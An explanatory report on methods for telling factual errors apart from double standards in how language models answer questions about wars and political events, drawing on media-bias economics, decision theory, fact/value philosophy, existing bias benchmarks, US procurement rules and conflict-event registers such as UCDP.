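# Telling factual skew from value skew in how language models treat political events

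## What factual skew and value skew are

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next words from a very large body of text, and its developers then train it further to answer questions. People ask these models about wars, coups, elections and protests, and the answers sometimes lean towards one side. The lean can come from wrong or missing facts, which is factual skew, or from the standard the model uses to judge the facts, which is value skew. Anyone who wants to repair the model needs to know which kind it has, because correcting a death toll, for example, won't stop the model from applying a double standard.

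Suppose two sides in a war each bomb a market, and each strike kills 40 civilians. An evaluator asks a model to rate how wrong each strike was, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 10, and it rates side A's strike 4 and side B's strike 7. Two explanations fit this gap equally well. The model may have picked up from its training a toll of 20 for A's strike and 40 for B's, and rated both by the same rule, adding a fixed number of points per death. Or it may have the right toll for both strikes but give a death caused by A half the weight of one caused by B.

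In this report, "belief" means whatever account of an event shapes a model's output. The term implies nothing about whether a model has beliefs the way a person does.

### Factual skew

Factual skew is a pattern of errors or gaps in what a model says happened that lean in one direction. A model that gets death tolls wrong at random, too high for side A about as often as too low, is inaccurate but not skewed. To find errors, an evaluator needs a reference record, which is an agreed account of the event with its range of uncertainty. If credible counts of the dead run from 30 to 50, an answer of 45 is not an error. But a model that always gives the top of the range for one side's strikes and the bottom for the other's would still be suspect.

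The skew takes several forms. A model may report a strike that never took place, or deny one that did (false occurrence). It may give a toll of 20 for a strike that killed 40 (wrong magnitude), or blame side B for a bomb that side A dropped (wrong attribution). It may leave A's strike out of a history of the war (omission). Or it may report both sides' strikes correctly, but open with B's and the names of the dead, and mention A's only in a subordinate clause near the end (unequal prominence). Someone who checks an answer sentence by sentence will catch a false toll but miss an omission.

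*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares how three outlets opened their stories about a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that US forces had killed "at least 54 Iraqis" and captured eight while fending off ambushes. The New York Times wrote of "as many as 54 insurgents", and added that Iraqis disputed the toll and were growing angrier. Al Jazeera reported that commanders had no proof of their count, and that the only corpses at the local hospital were those of civilians, including a child. All three openings could be true, though they give sharply different impressions.

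Gentzkow and colleagues define bias as a systematic difference in how outlets turn facts into reports. An outlet gathers raw facts *s* from a set *S* and uses a reporting strategy σ to turn them into a report *n* from a set *N*. In distortion, *N* and *S* are the same set, so the report amounts to a claim about *s*, and one can check whether σ(*s*) = *s* and, if not, how far off it is. In filtering, *N* is smaller or coarser than *S*. An outlet with a thousand facts and room for ten has to select, and an outlet that must reduce a long record to one endorsement has to summarise. The Samarra stories include examples of both. Only Fox mentioned the eight prisoners and only Al Jazeera mentioned the hospital, which is selection, while "at least 54" and "as many as 54" are coarse summaries of the same uncertain count.

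A model can slant a story without stating a falsehood by filtering what it includes. A 200-word answer about a ten-year war leaves out nearly everything, and the choice of what to keep can consistently favour one side. Gentzkow and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence on how common each form of bias is among news outlets, but thought it clear that filtering plays a large part.

Filtering is also harder to score than distortion, which can be measured against a truthful report. One selection of facts can be to the left or right of another, but only in special cases does it make sense to call a selection unbiased. To call an omission a skew, an evaluator therefore needs a comparison, such as how fully the same model treats similar acts by the other side, or how much weight the event has in the reference record.

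Gentzkow and colleagues count some omissions as distortion, as well as false statements. If an outlet knows of a scandal and has room to report it but prints nothing, they call that distortion because nothing forced the omission. This applies fairly well to models. A short summary of a war has to leave out most strikes, but a model that has the toll of A's strike and answers a direct question about it with generalities about the fog of war had room for the fact and left it out.

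They also quote the political scientist Anthony Downs, who held in 1957 that all selection of facts is evaluative to some extent. Downs is probably right that many omissions come from value judgments, such as the belief that one set of deaths mattered more. But "factual skew" describes what is wrong with the account, whatever caused it. A gap in the record can come from an editor's sympathies or from a shortage of reporters on one side of the front.

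### Value skew

Value skew is a difference in how a model judges an event that remains when the facts are the same. It has two forms.

A model applies a double standard when it judges the same act differently depending on who did it. This is the form of skew most people mean when they call a model biased. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case tells the model that each strike killed 40 civilians in a crowded market, without warning and with no military target nearby, and the model still rates A's strike 4 and B's 7. If the ratings are based on those facts and on no other assumed difference between the strikes, the remaining three-point gap is a double standard.

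In a level shift, the model treats both sides alike but judges everyone more harshly or more leniently than some comparison model or group does. Given the same facts, it might rate both strikes 4 where another model rates both 7. A test that only compares the two sides will not detect this. Comparing the models cannot settle whether 4 is too lenient, because that is a moral question. An evaluator can report only that the model is more lenient than a specific model or group, and the apparent size of the shift depends on which one is chosen (a panel of pacifists, say, or of army officers).

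A level shift can still look like partisanship. If side A carried out nine of every ten strikes in the war, a model that is lenient about all strikes will seem to B's supporters to favor A.

The condition that two cases involve "the same facts" is hard to meet. A strike after a warning differs from a strike without one, so a model that rates the two differently has not shown skew. Mixed terms such as "massacre" make the condition harder to meet because they describe and judge an event at once.

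### One rating, two unknowns

The problem has a simple formal statement. Let *b* stand for the facts of an event as the model has them, and *v* for the standard that turns facts into a verdict. The judgement is then

*J* = *v*(*b*).

The evaluator observes *J* but doesn't know *b* or *v*. Suppose the standard in the invented case is linear, so that a rating equals 1 plus the number of deaths times a weight per death. Side A's rating of 4 then fits every row of this table.

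| Toll in the model's account of A's strike | Weight per death | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.075 | 4 |

If the true toll is 40 and the true weight for deaths caused by B is 0.15, the top row shows only factual skew, the bottom row shows only a double standard, and the middle row shows some of each. The rating reflects only the product of toll and weight. Asking about more events does not help by itself, because a hundred of A's strikes yield a hundred ratings but involve 101 unknowns, which are the toll of each strike and the one weight they share.

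Newspaper endorsements have the same structure. In the filtering model of Gentzkow and colleagues, an outlet sees a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours the right, and reports in favour of the right whenever the number passes a threshold. A right-leaning outlet is one with a low threshold. Readers in the filtering model know the threshold before they see the report, so they can allow for it, but the evaluator of a language model does not know the language model's threshold.

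Decision theorists ran into the problem long ago, in trying to read a person's beliefs off her choices. Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s that if someone's choices among uncertain options obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she were adding up, over all the possible states of the world, the probability of each state times the utility of what she would get in it. His result seemed to yield both her probabilities and her utilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that it does not. Take her probabilities *p*(*s*) and utilities *u*(*x*), with no state at zero. Pick any other probabilities *q*(*s*), also without zeros, and define a new utility that varies with the state:

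*u*ₛ(*x*) = [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] · *u*(*x*).

Multiplying by *q*(*s*) cancels the *q*(*s*), so every option keeps its old value and the new pair predicts exactly the same choices. For example, a person who is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it stays dry seems to put the chance of rain at one half. But they could also put it at one third and value the prize twice as much in the rain. Choices identify belief and utility only as a pair, much as the ratings above identify only a product.

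Breaking the tie requires another assumption or another kind of evidence, and Baccelli reviews the options. A theorist can assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. This restores Savage's result, but nothing in the choices supports the assumption. She can ask people what they think, which strict followers of the choice-only method refuse to do. Or she can study situations where people can influence which state occurs. Much of the literature held that choice data could reveal beliefs only in such situations. Baccelli disputes this, arguing that some alternatives to expected utility are less exposed to the problem.

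*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) offers another route, which uses a second set of preferences, over lotteries that pay out a state and a prize together. Because the lottery fixes the odds, these preferences reflect a person's utility alone, not her own opinion of the odds. Combined with her ordinary choices, they determine her probabilities. The proof requires the two sets of preferences to agree within any single state.

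Each of these methods has a counterpart for language models. An evaluator can assume that the model applies one standard to everybody, but whether it does is part of what she is trying to find out. She can ask the model how many people died. Or she can state the toll in the prompt and ask for a verdict on the facts supplied, which corresponds to the lottery with fixed odds. This last method requires an assumption analogous to the agreement within states. The model must accept the supplied facts instead of dismissing the scenario as false, and must judge the stipulated strike by the standard it would apply to one it learned about in training.

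Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much depends on assumptions like these. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they consider a machine that watches a human and tries to infer what the human wants. They model the human as a reward function *R*, which represents the human's wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the reasoning and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so observing more behaviour does not narrow down the possible reward functions.

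A preference for simple explanations doesn't settle what a person wants either. Someone who sensibly pursues what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wants, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. An even simpler description is that she wants nothing and just acts as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that no observation can supply.

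The parallel is loose, because their subject is a human and false beliefs are only one part of their planner. Still, the result bears on the evaluator, because a model's answer to "how many died?" is also just behaviour, and nothing guarantees that the toll in that answer is the one behind the verdict. Intervening gives the evaluator an assumption she can partly check. If she raises the supplied toll from 20 to 40 and the rating does not change, she has learned that the rating did not depend on the supplied number.

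### A changed object or a changed judgement

Psychologists have encountered the same distinction in people. Solomon Asch, who studied how groups influence opinion, argued in 1940 that influence mostly changes what people take a thing to be, and that their attitudes then follow (summarised in Wood, 2000, *Attitude change*). *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) recounts a 1948 study in which Asch told some students that their peers thought badly of "politicians" and told others that their peers thought well of them. The first group took the word to mean corrupt machine politicians, while the second thought of statesmen like Franklin D. Roosevelt. The two groups would have rated "politicians" differently without disagreeing about any actual politician. Asch later went further in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, doubting that one can usually change a person's judgement of an object without first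 changing what the person knows or assumes about it.

Factual skew changes what an event is taken to be, while value skew changes how the event is judged once the facts are settled. If Asch's doubt held for language models, much of what looks like a double standard would turn out to be a difference in assumed facts.

Cohen's own experiments suggest that the two can move together. He gave liberal and conservative students a newspaper report on a welfare proposal that was either generous, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, or harsh, with $250. The report also stated which party backed the proposal. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated it 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it, while conservatives rated it 2.69 and 5.49. The content of the policy had no direct effect on either group's ratings, although nearly all the students remembered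 it accurately afterwards. In a later experiment in the series, Cohen traced the effect of party backing to changes in both the factual qualities people assumed the policy had and its moral connotations for them.

The finding is about people with party loyalties and may not carry over to models, but it shows how factual skew can be mistaken for value skew. A prompt that fixes the death toll leaves other facts open, such as whether the pilots knew the market was full. A model that fills those gaps charitably for A and uncharitably for B will seem to have a double standard, when the difference is in the facts it assumed.

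### Where either skew can enter

Developers build a model in stages, and either skew can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. If that text covers B's strikes far more often than A's, a factual skew can follow. The text also includes commentary that judges the events, and the model may pick up a standard of judgement from it.

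Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and whoever chooses the set can tilt the facts, the verdicts or both. Post-training is the wider term for what developers do after pretraining to turn a predictor of text into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and usually also reinforcement learning, in which human raters or another program score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model's verdicts will shift if raters prefer gentle language about A, and its account of what happened will shift if they mark down a true but unwelcome death toll.

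Prompting does not change a model's parameters. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, made up of the user's question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and any documents a search tool fetches. Even if a model shows neither skew otherwise, an instruction to sympathise with one side can skew its verdict, and a search that returns only one side's newspapers can skew the facts it reports in the same answer.

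## Sorting questions and answers into factual, evaluative and mixed parts

Suppose an evaluator asks a model, "Why did side A massacre the shoppers?" and gets an evasive reply. The question assumes that A dropped the bomb, that shoppers died and that the act deserves a word as harsh as "massacre", and any of these assumptions may have caused the evasion. So the evaluator labels each question as factual, evaluative or mixed before using it, and later labels each sentence of the answer in the same way.

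### Two checks for each statement

For every statement she asks what evidence would settle it, and whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it. A statement is factual if evidence could settle it, at least in principle, and people who agreed on the facts would no longer disagree about it. It is evaluative if they could still disagree after agreeing on every fact. A mixed statement makes a claim that evidence could refute and also a judgement that evidence alone can't settle.

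The fall of Srebrenica is a good event to practise on. In July 1995, during the war in Bosnia, the Bosnian Serb army captured the town, a UN-declared safe area guarded by a Dutch battalion. Over the following days, the army killed thousands of Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys. Investigators later dug up the mass graves and matched remains to relatives by DNA, and a UN tribunal tried the commanders, so the record is unusually full.

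| Statement | What evidence would settle it | Could people who agree on the facts still differ? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian Serb forces entered Srebrenica on 11 July 1995. | Film, UN and military records | No | Factual |
| They killed more than 7,000 men and boys. | Graves, DNA matches, lists of the missing | No | Factual |
| Earlier NATO air strikes would have saved the town. | Military records bear on it, but nothing is conclusive | No | Factual |
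| Killing the prisoners was wrong. | None | Yes | Evaluative |
| The Dutch battalion should have fought for the town. | None on its own | Yes | Evaluative |
| Bosnian Serb forces liberated Srebrenica. | Records of who held the town settle only part of it | Yes | Mixed |
| The killings were a massacre. | Evidence about numbers, and about whether the victims could defend themselves | Yes, about borderline cases and about the condemnation | Mixed |
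| The killings were genocide. | Evidence about the acts and the intent behind them | Yes, about how to read the law | Mixed |

A question can be factual even if nobody can know the answer. Whether earlier air strikes would have changed what happened in July 1995 is one example, and a grader should mark down a confident yes and a confident no alike. An evaluative statement can also be uncontroversial. Almost everyone agrees that killing the prisoners was wrong, and a model that agrees has not shown skew just by making a judgement. The statement about the Dutch battalion is evaluative, but a sensible answer depends on facts, such as how many soldiers it had and whether air support was coming. The evaluator has to establish those facts before she infers what standard the model applied.

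The trouble with questions is usually what they presuppose. "Why did the UN betray Srebrenica?" presupposes that UN troops failed to protect the town, which is factual, and that the failure was a betrayal, which is mixed. If a model replies that there was no betrayal, the evaluator can't tell which part the model rejects. She learns more by first asking what the Dutch battalion did between 11 and 13 July, then stating those actions in a separate question and asking whether they were wrong.

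Sorting an answer often means splitting its sentences into smaller parts. In the invented sentence "After liberating the town, Serb forces regrettably executed some prisoners," the claim that Serb forces took the town is factual, "liberating" is mixed, and "regrettably" is evaluative and strangely mild. "Some" is factual but badly misleading when more than 7,000 people were killed.

Verdicts that an answer attributes to someone else need a separate label. "Serb nationalists call the capture a liberation", for example, is a true factual claim about what Serb nationalists say. But an answer can still convey a judgement through its choice of whom to quote, so the grader should also count how many verdicts come from each side. Labels don't show what an answer omits, so the grader still needs to compare it with the reference record.

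### Can a mixed term be split?

Philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of words like "massacre" can be separated into a description and an attitude. R. M. Hare, writing in the mid-twentieth century, thought it could. On a view like his, "cruel" means roughly "causing great suffering", plus disapproval. Someone who didn't disapprove could report the same fact in other words, and a grader could translate every mixed term into a factual claim and a value judgment.

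In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam denied that the meaning of "cruel" can be split into a factual description and a value judgement. He pointed out that surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel, and that a person can be very cruel without causing obvious pain, for instance by corrupting a gifted young person so that their talent is wasted. Describing cruelty as causing "needless" or "unjustified" pain doesn't make the description purely factual, because those words are evaluative too. John McDowell had argued in 1981 that someone who did not grasp the evaluative point of a word like "cruel" might be unable to predict which new cases it covers.

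"Massacre" seems to fit Putnam's view fairly well. A factual definition such as "killing many people" also covers battles. "Killing many defenceless people" is closer, but graders must decide whether a fleeing soldier who has dropped his rifle counts as defenceless, and their answer may depend on whether they think shooting him was wrong.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka defended the split in 2009 by proposing that the descriptive part of a mixed term can be incomplete. On their account, a speaker who applies the term to an act attributes to it some features of a general kind, without specifying exactly which, and adds that those features make it good or bad. This preserves the split but doesn't help a grader much, because different speakers will fill in the features differently.

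She doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both camps accept that a sentence with a mixed term has implications she can check. "Bosnian Serb forces liberated Srebrenica" implies that they took the town from the Bosnian government's side, and she can compare that plain version with the record. On Hare's view the plain version leaves out only an attitude, but on Putnam's it loses part of the meaning, so she should keep the original beside it. She can test any rewrite by asking whether people who would use the loaded word and people who would refuse it both accept the plain version as accurate.

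The evaluator then grades the choice of word separately. In an invented example, a model describes ten killings of prisoners by each side in a war, and uses "massacre" for two of the killings by side A and eight of those by side B. The evaluator can count these uses without settling what "massacre" means. The difference does not by itself prove value skew, because A's victims may have been armed in the model's account, so the evaluator should ask the model whether the victims of each killing had weapons.

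Graders will still disagree, and a study should publish how much. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. In an invented case, two annotators each label 50 of 100 sentences factual, 20 evaluative and 30 mixed, and they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38, so κ is 0.42/0.62, or about 0.68. For comparison, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, reported a κ of 0.77 for whether agreeing with a survey statement was left-wing or right-wing, and 0.68 for whether a model's free-text answer agreed with the statement. One overall κ can hide a problem, though. If nearly all the disagreements concern mixed terms, the factual results are safe and the results on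 word choice aren't, so agreement should appear label by label.

### Legal terms

"Genocide" and "aggression" are mixed terms with legal definitions. The 1948 Genocide Convention lists certain acts, such as killing members of a group, and requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Each element requires evidence, but calling an event genocide also condemns it in about the strongest terms available.

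Legal rules narrow disagreement without removing it. In the case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal had to decide whether the Muslims of Srebrenica, about 40,000 people, were a "substantial" part of the Bosnian Muslims. Two lawyers could agree on every order, grave and census figure and still read "substantial" differently. Their disagreement would be about law, and should not be scored as a factual error or as sympathy with the killers. The tribunal's appeals chamber held in 2004 that the part was substantial and that the killings were genocide. The International Court of Justice also found in 2007 that the killings were genocide.

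"Aggression" leaves more room for judgement. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition covers a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or independence. For an individual to be guilty of the crime of aggression, the statute of the International Criminal Court also requires a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter, judged by its character, gravity and scale. Who crossed the border first is a factual question, but deciding whether the violation was "manifest" requires judgement.

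A grader can replace the word "genocide" with claims about its legal elements and about court rulings. "The appeals chamber ruled in 2004 that the Srebrenica killings were genocide" is a factual claim, and a model is wrong if it denies it. If a model accepts the ruling but rejects the label, the grader should ask it which element is missing. Where no court has ruled, the grader can only go through the elements one at a time. If a model reports the ruling but never uses the word, that belongs under word choice. The grader should then compare how the model describes other events on which courts have ruled, such as the 1994 killings in Rwanda.

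### How existing tests mix the two

Most tests of political bias in language models don't separate the factual and evaluative parts of an answer. Many use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks users to agree or disagree with a list of propositions. One proposition reads, "Because corporations cannot be trusted to voluntarily protect the environment, they require regulation." A model could disagree because it believes corporations will protect the environment voluntarily, because it believes regulation achieves little, or because it gives the environment little weight. The first two reasons are factual and the last is evaluative, but the quiz records the same answer for all three.

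Faulborn and colleagues object that the quiz has little documentation, that some of its propositions are loaded and that others, like one on astrology, are irrelevant. They gave 11 models 30 versions of each of 89 statements, drawn from the quiz and the World Values Survey, an established academic questionnaire. They found that the quiz exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. Models with instruction training generally leaned left on both sets of statements, but the size of the lean often changed with the wording. Some of the study's own prompts mix factual and evaluative questions. Two of the ten introductory phrases told the model to decide on the "truthfulness" of a statement, and one of the statements was that it is good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. That statement is mostly evaluative, and a model that calls it "false" may be expressing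 disapproval or predicting how such governments perform.

Developers' own tests use open-ended answers, which are closer to what users see. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic with five versions running from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model scores every answer on five axes:

- user invalidation, which is dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond factual disagreement
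- user escalation, which is echoing and amplifying the user's slant
- personal political expression, where the model presents political opinions as its own
- asymmetric coverage, which is stressing one perspective or omitting others where several legitimate ones exist and the user has not asked for one side
- political refusals, where the model declines a political question without a valid reason

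None of the five axes measures accuracy. OpenAI correctly notes that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct", and the asymmetric coverage axis is meant to catch much of it. But its definition concerns perspectives and does not separate a missing fact from a missing opinion. An answer about Srebrenica that left out the killings could get the same mark as one that left out the argument over the UN's responsibility. Applying the word "legitimate" also requires a factual judgment. Some people deny that the killings took place, and a grader has to decide whether any evidence supports the denial before it can judge whether an answer should include their view.

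The charged questions also add presuppositions. One asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization" while "children literally die seeking asylum", which combines a checkable claim about deaths with two mixed terms. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions pulled its models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. That could reflect the models' standards, or the liberal questions may have contained more claims the models treated as true. The scores don't distinguish these explanations. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so the test would miss any skew that comes from the sources a search returns.

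Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to paired requests, such as a request to argue for one party's health policy and a matching request for the other's. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The main criterion, even-handedness, is whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The other two criteria are whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

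Anthropic's paired-prompt test comes closer to testing for a double standard, and it seems fair to expect equal effort on persuasive essays. That expectation is less fair for factual requests, such as the prompts that ask what research supports a claim. If ten good studies support one claim and a single weak study supports its rival, a truthful model will give answers of unequal strength, and the criterion as Anthropic describes it does not allow for that. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but the test does not score it. Sorting the pairs first would fix much of this, because the evaluator could require symmetry for evaluative requests and check answers to factual ones against the evidence.

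In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Models may apply a rubric more consistently than people do, but they may also share blind spots, and high agreement doesn't rule those out. Graders also need a shared definition of "even-handed". Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them.

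In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) go further towards grading language separately, scoring rhetoric and helpfulness on separate scales. They point out that "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" leaves a different impression when the two halves swap places, though the words and facts stay the same. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent rhetoric and 76.3% for helpfulness. But the test pairs subjects that differ in fact as well as in political associations, such as Obama and Reagan, or Christianity and Islam. Two presidents with different records should not get identical criticism, and the score alone can't show how much of a difference in tone their records justify.

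### Truth-trained models that leaned left

A 2024 experiment shows how hard results are to interpret when a test of truth is combined with a test of politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning, to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of a small open model, Pythia, and four datasets that covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple generated facts. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

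Fulay and colleagues searched their training datasets for political keywords, read the flagged examples, and found political content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They removed it before training the models they report, so explicit political content is unlikely to explain any political skew in those models.

Style could also have caused the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for instance, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. The researchers trained a simple classifier that saw only runs of up to three words, and checked whether it leaned the same way. It did on the generated facts, which suggests that style explains the result there. On the other three datasets, its scores were not clearly related to the lean.

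A third possibility is that the facts correlate with party, so a model that scores truth well will favour whichever side makes more true claims on a given topic. Fulay and colleagues did not test this directly, but their breakdown by topic offers some evidence. In the truth-trained models, the climate term was small and not statistically significant, though one would expect a large one because the science is settled and the parties disagree about it. The strongest leftward term was for labour unions, and right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. These results count somewhat against the explanation but don't rule it out. The cause is still unknown, though Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist outside the team, suggested in MIT News' *Study* that language models learn tangled representations, so training for one task can bring out unintended biases.

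Part of the difficulty lies in the test statements. In one pair, the left-leaning statement holds that a woman should have the right to choose an abortion and the right-leaning one that abortion should be illegal. Both are evaluative, so neither can be scored for truth, and a gap between their scores can't reflect superior knowledge. Another pair sets the claim that clean energy investment will create jobs against the claim that subsidies distort the market and waste money. Those are mostly predictions, and one may be better supported than the other, so a gap there might reflect superior knowledge. The result would have been much easier to interpret if the researchers had labelled the pairs and reported the kinds separately. It also concerns small reward models from an earlier generation, so it provides little evidence of how a current assistant would answer.

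### Two requirements in US procurement

The United States government has written a version of the distinction into its purchasing rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and forbids developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

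The order treats factual and value skew differently. A vendor can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing things like the model's standing instructions, while disclosure doesn't satisfy the truth-seeking principle. This difference makes sense because a judgement that readers can see and discount does less harm than a falsehood. But the ban on encoding judgements covers only what developers do intentionally, so it might not cover a double standard that a model absorbed from its training text.

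The order's own examples mix factual and evaluative questions. Its account of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" includes the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", a factual failing, but also the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Those terms are at least mixed, since researchers dispute the evidence for them and other people dispute what they imply.

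Guidance from the White House budget office, under its director, Russell Vought, followed in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) keeps truth-seeking and neutrality as separate principles, whose importance varies with the use. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. Agencies may also ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts.

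The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a May 2026 letter to contracting officers, sets separate duties for truth-seeking and neutrality. For truth-seeking, the contractor must use suitable accuracy benchmarks, document where the model is unreliable and correct repeated errors. For neutrality, it must run tests such as prompt pairs and remedy systematic bias. The letter also widens neutrality from intentions to results, because a model may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This creates a conflict that was mostly absent from the order. Denial of the Srebrenica killings, for example, is a viewpoint, and a truthful model will systematically disfavour it. The clause has no rule for which duty prevails, so a contractor would need to sort factual from evaluative disputes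 before it could comply with both.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has moved the other way. Its draft clause from March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. The June draft was stricter and required contractors to "ensure" compliance, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, keeps only the factual principle as a duty. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty, and that the clause no longer bans embedding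 partisan or ideological judgements.

Neutrality still applies, because the president's order continues to bind the agencies and the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant, and that it could mean very different things to different people.

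## Measuring what a model says happened

Once the evaluator has separated the factual questions from the value questions, she needs events to ask about, a record to check the answers against, and a score that shows which way the errors lean. She has to choose the events carefully, because a bad sample can hide the skew.

### Drawing the sample

A list of well-known events is a bad starting point for measuring factual skew, because events become well known partly through press coverage. If reporters wrote about B's strikes and ignored A's, a list of famous strikes will consist mostly of B's, and a model that has no information about A's strikes will still score well. Benchmarks such as *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of notable world events, can show whether a model has up-to-date information but are not much use for detecting this kind of gap.

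A register that applies the same rules to every event is better. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden publishes one. *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes the current version, which covers the world from 1989 to the end of 2025. Each entry is an incident at a specific place and date in which an organised group or government used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result. Because the threshold is so low, the register includes many incidents that few people outside the area will remember.

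The evaluator lists each side's strikes, sorts them into bands by death toll, and draws the same number for each side from each band. Without the bands, the model might seem to cover the side with the deadlier strikes better just because large events generate more text.

Some columns in UCDP's data are easy to misread. The deaths listed for each side are the people that side lost, not the people it killed. In a war between a government and rebels, "side A" is always the government, whoever attacked. UCDP counts civilians who die in fighting between two armed groups in a single column that doesn't show who killed them, so the evaluator has to establish responsibility from the reports UCDP cites.

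### Writing the reference record

She writes the reference record before she questions the model, so that its answers can't influence what she counts as true. For each event she records the place, the date, who was responsible, the toll with its range, and her sources. She leaves out entries that merge several incidents into one total. She also leaves out entries with uncertain dates, because it would be unfair to mark a model wrong on a question about a strike on 3 May if the strike may have happened on 5 May.

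UCDP gives a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for each event. In *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) warn against treating the low and high figures as a confidence interval. The figures reflect what the sources reported, and in about half of the entries the low estimate equals the best one. UCDP records vague reports of "many" deaths as 3. The researchers also asked UCDP's coders how much they trusted the figures. For an event recorded at 13 deaths, one coder put the chance that 13 was exactly right at 64% and the chance of a higher toll at about one in five.

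A model can also appear to make an error when it only defines a term differently from the dataset. UCDP, which does not use the legal definition of a civilian, counts members of parliament and local councillors as representatives of the government. A model that calls a murdered councillor a civilian therefore disagrees with UCDP's label without being wrong about what happened.

Registers contain errors too. *LEMONADE* (2025) describes a check that ACLED, another large conflict register, ran on 1,265 of its own events. Reviewers found 32 events with missing entities, 12 with inaccurate locations, 5 of the wrong type and 30 with other problems, or about 6% of the total if no event had two faults. So when a model contradicts the record, the evaluator should check the sources before scoring an error.

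### Four questions about each event

The evaluator asks about occurrence, magnitude, responsibility and sequence, each in a fresh conversation so that one question doesn't give away the answer to another. For A's strike on the market she might ask:

- Did anything happen at the market on 3 May?
- How many people died in the explosion at the market on 3 May?
- Who caused the explosion?
- Which came first, the explosion at the market or the shelling of the bus station?

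The order of events is easy to forget, but it often determines who seems to have been retaliating. A model could report every toll correctly and still make A's strike look like a reprisal by placing B's shelling before it.

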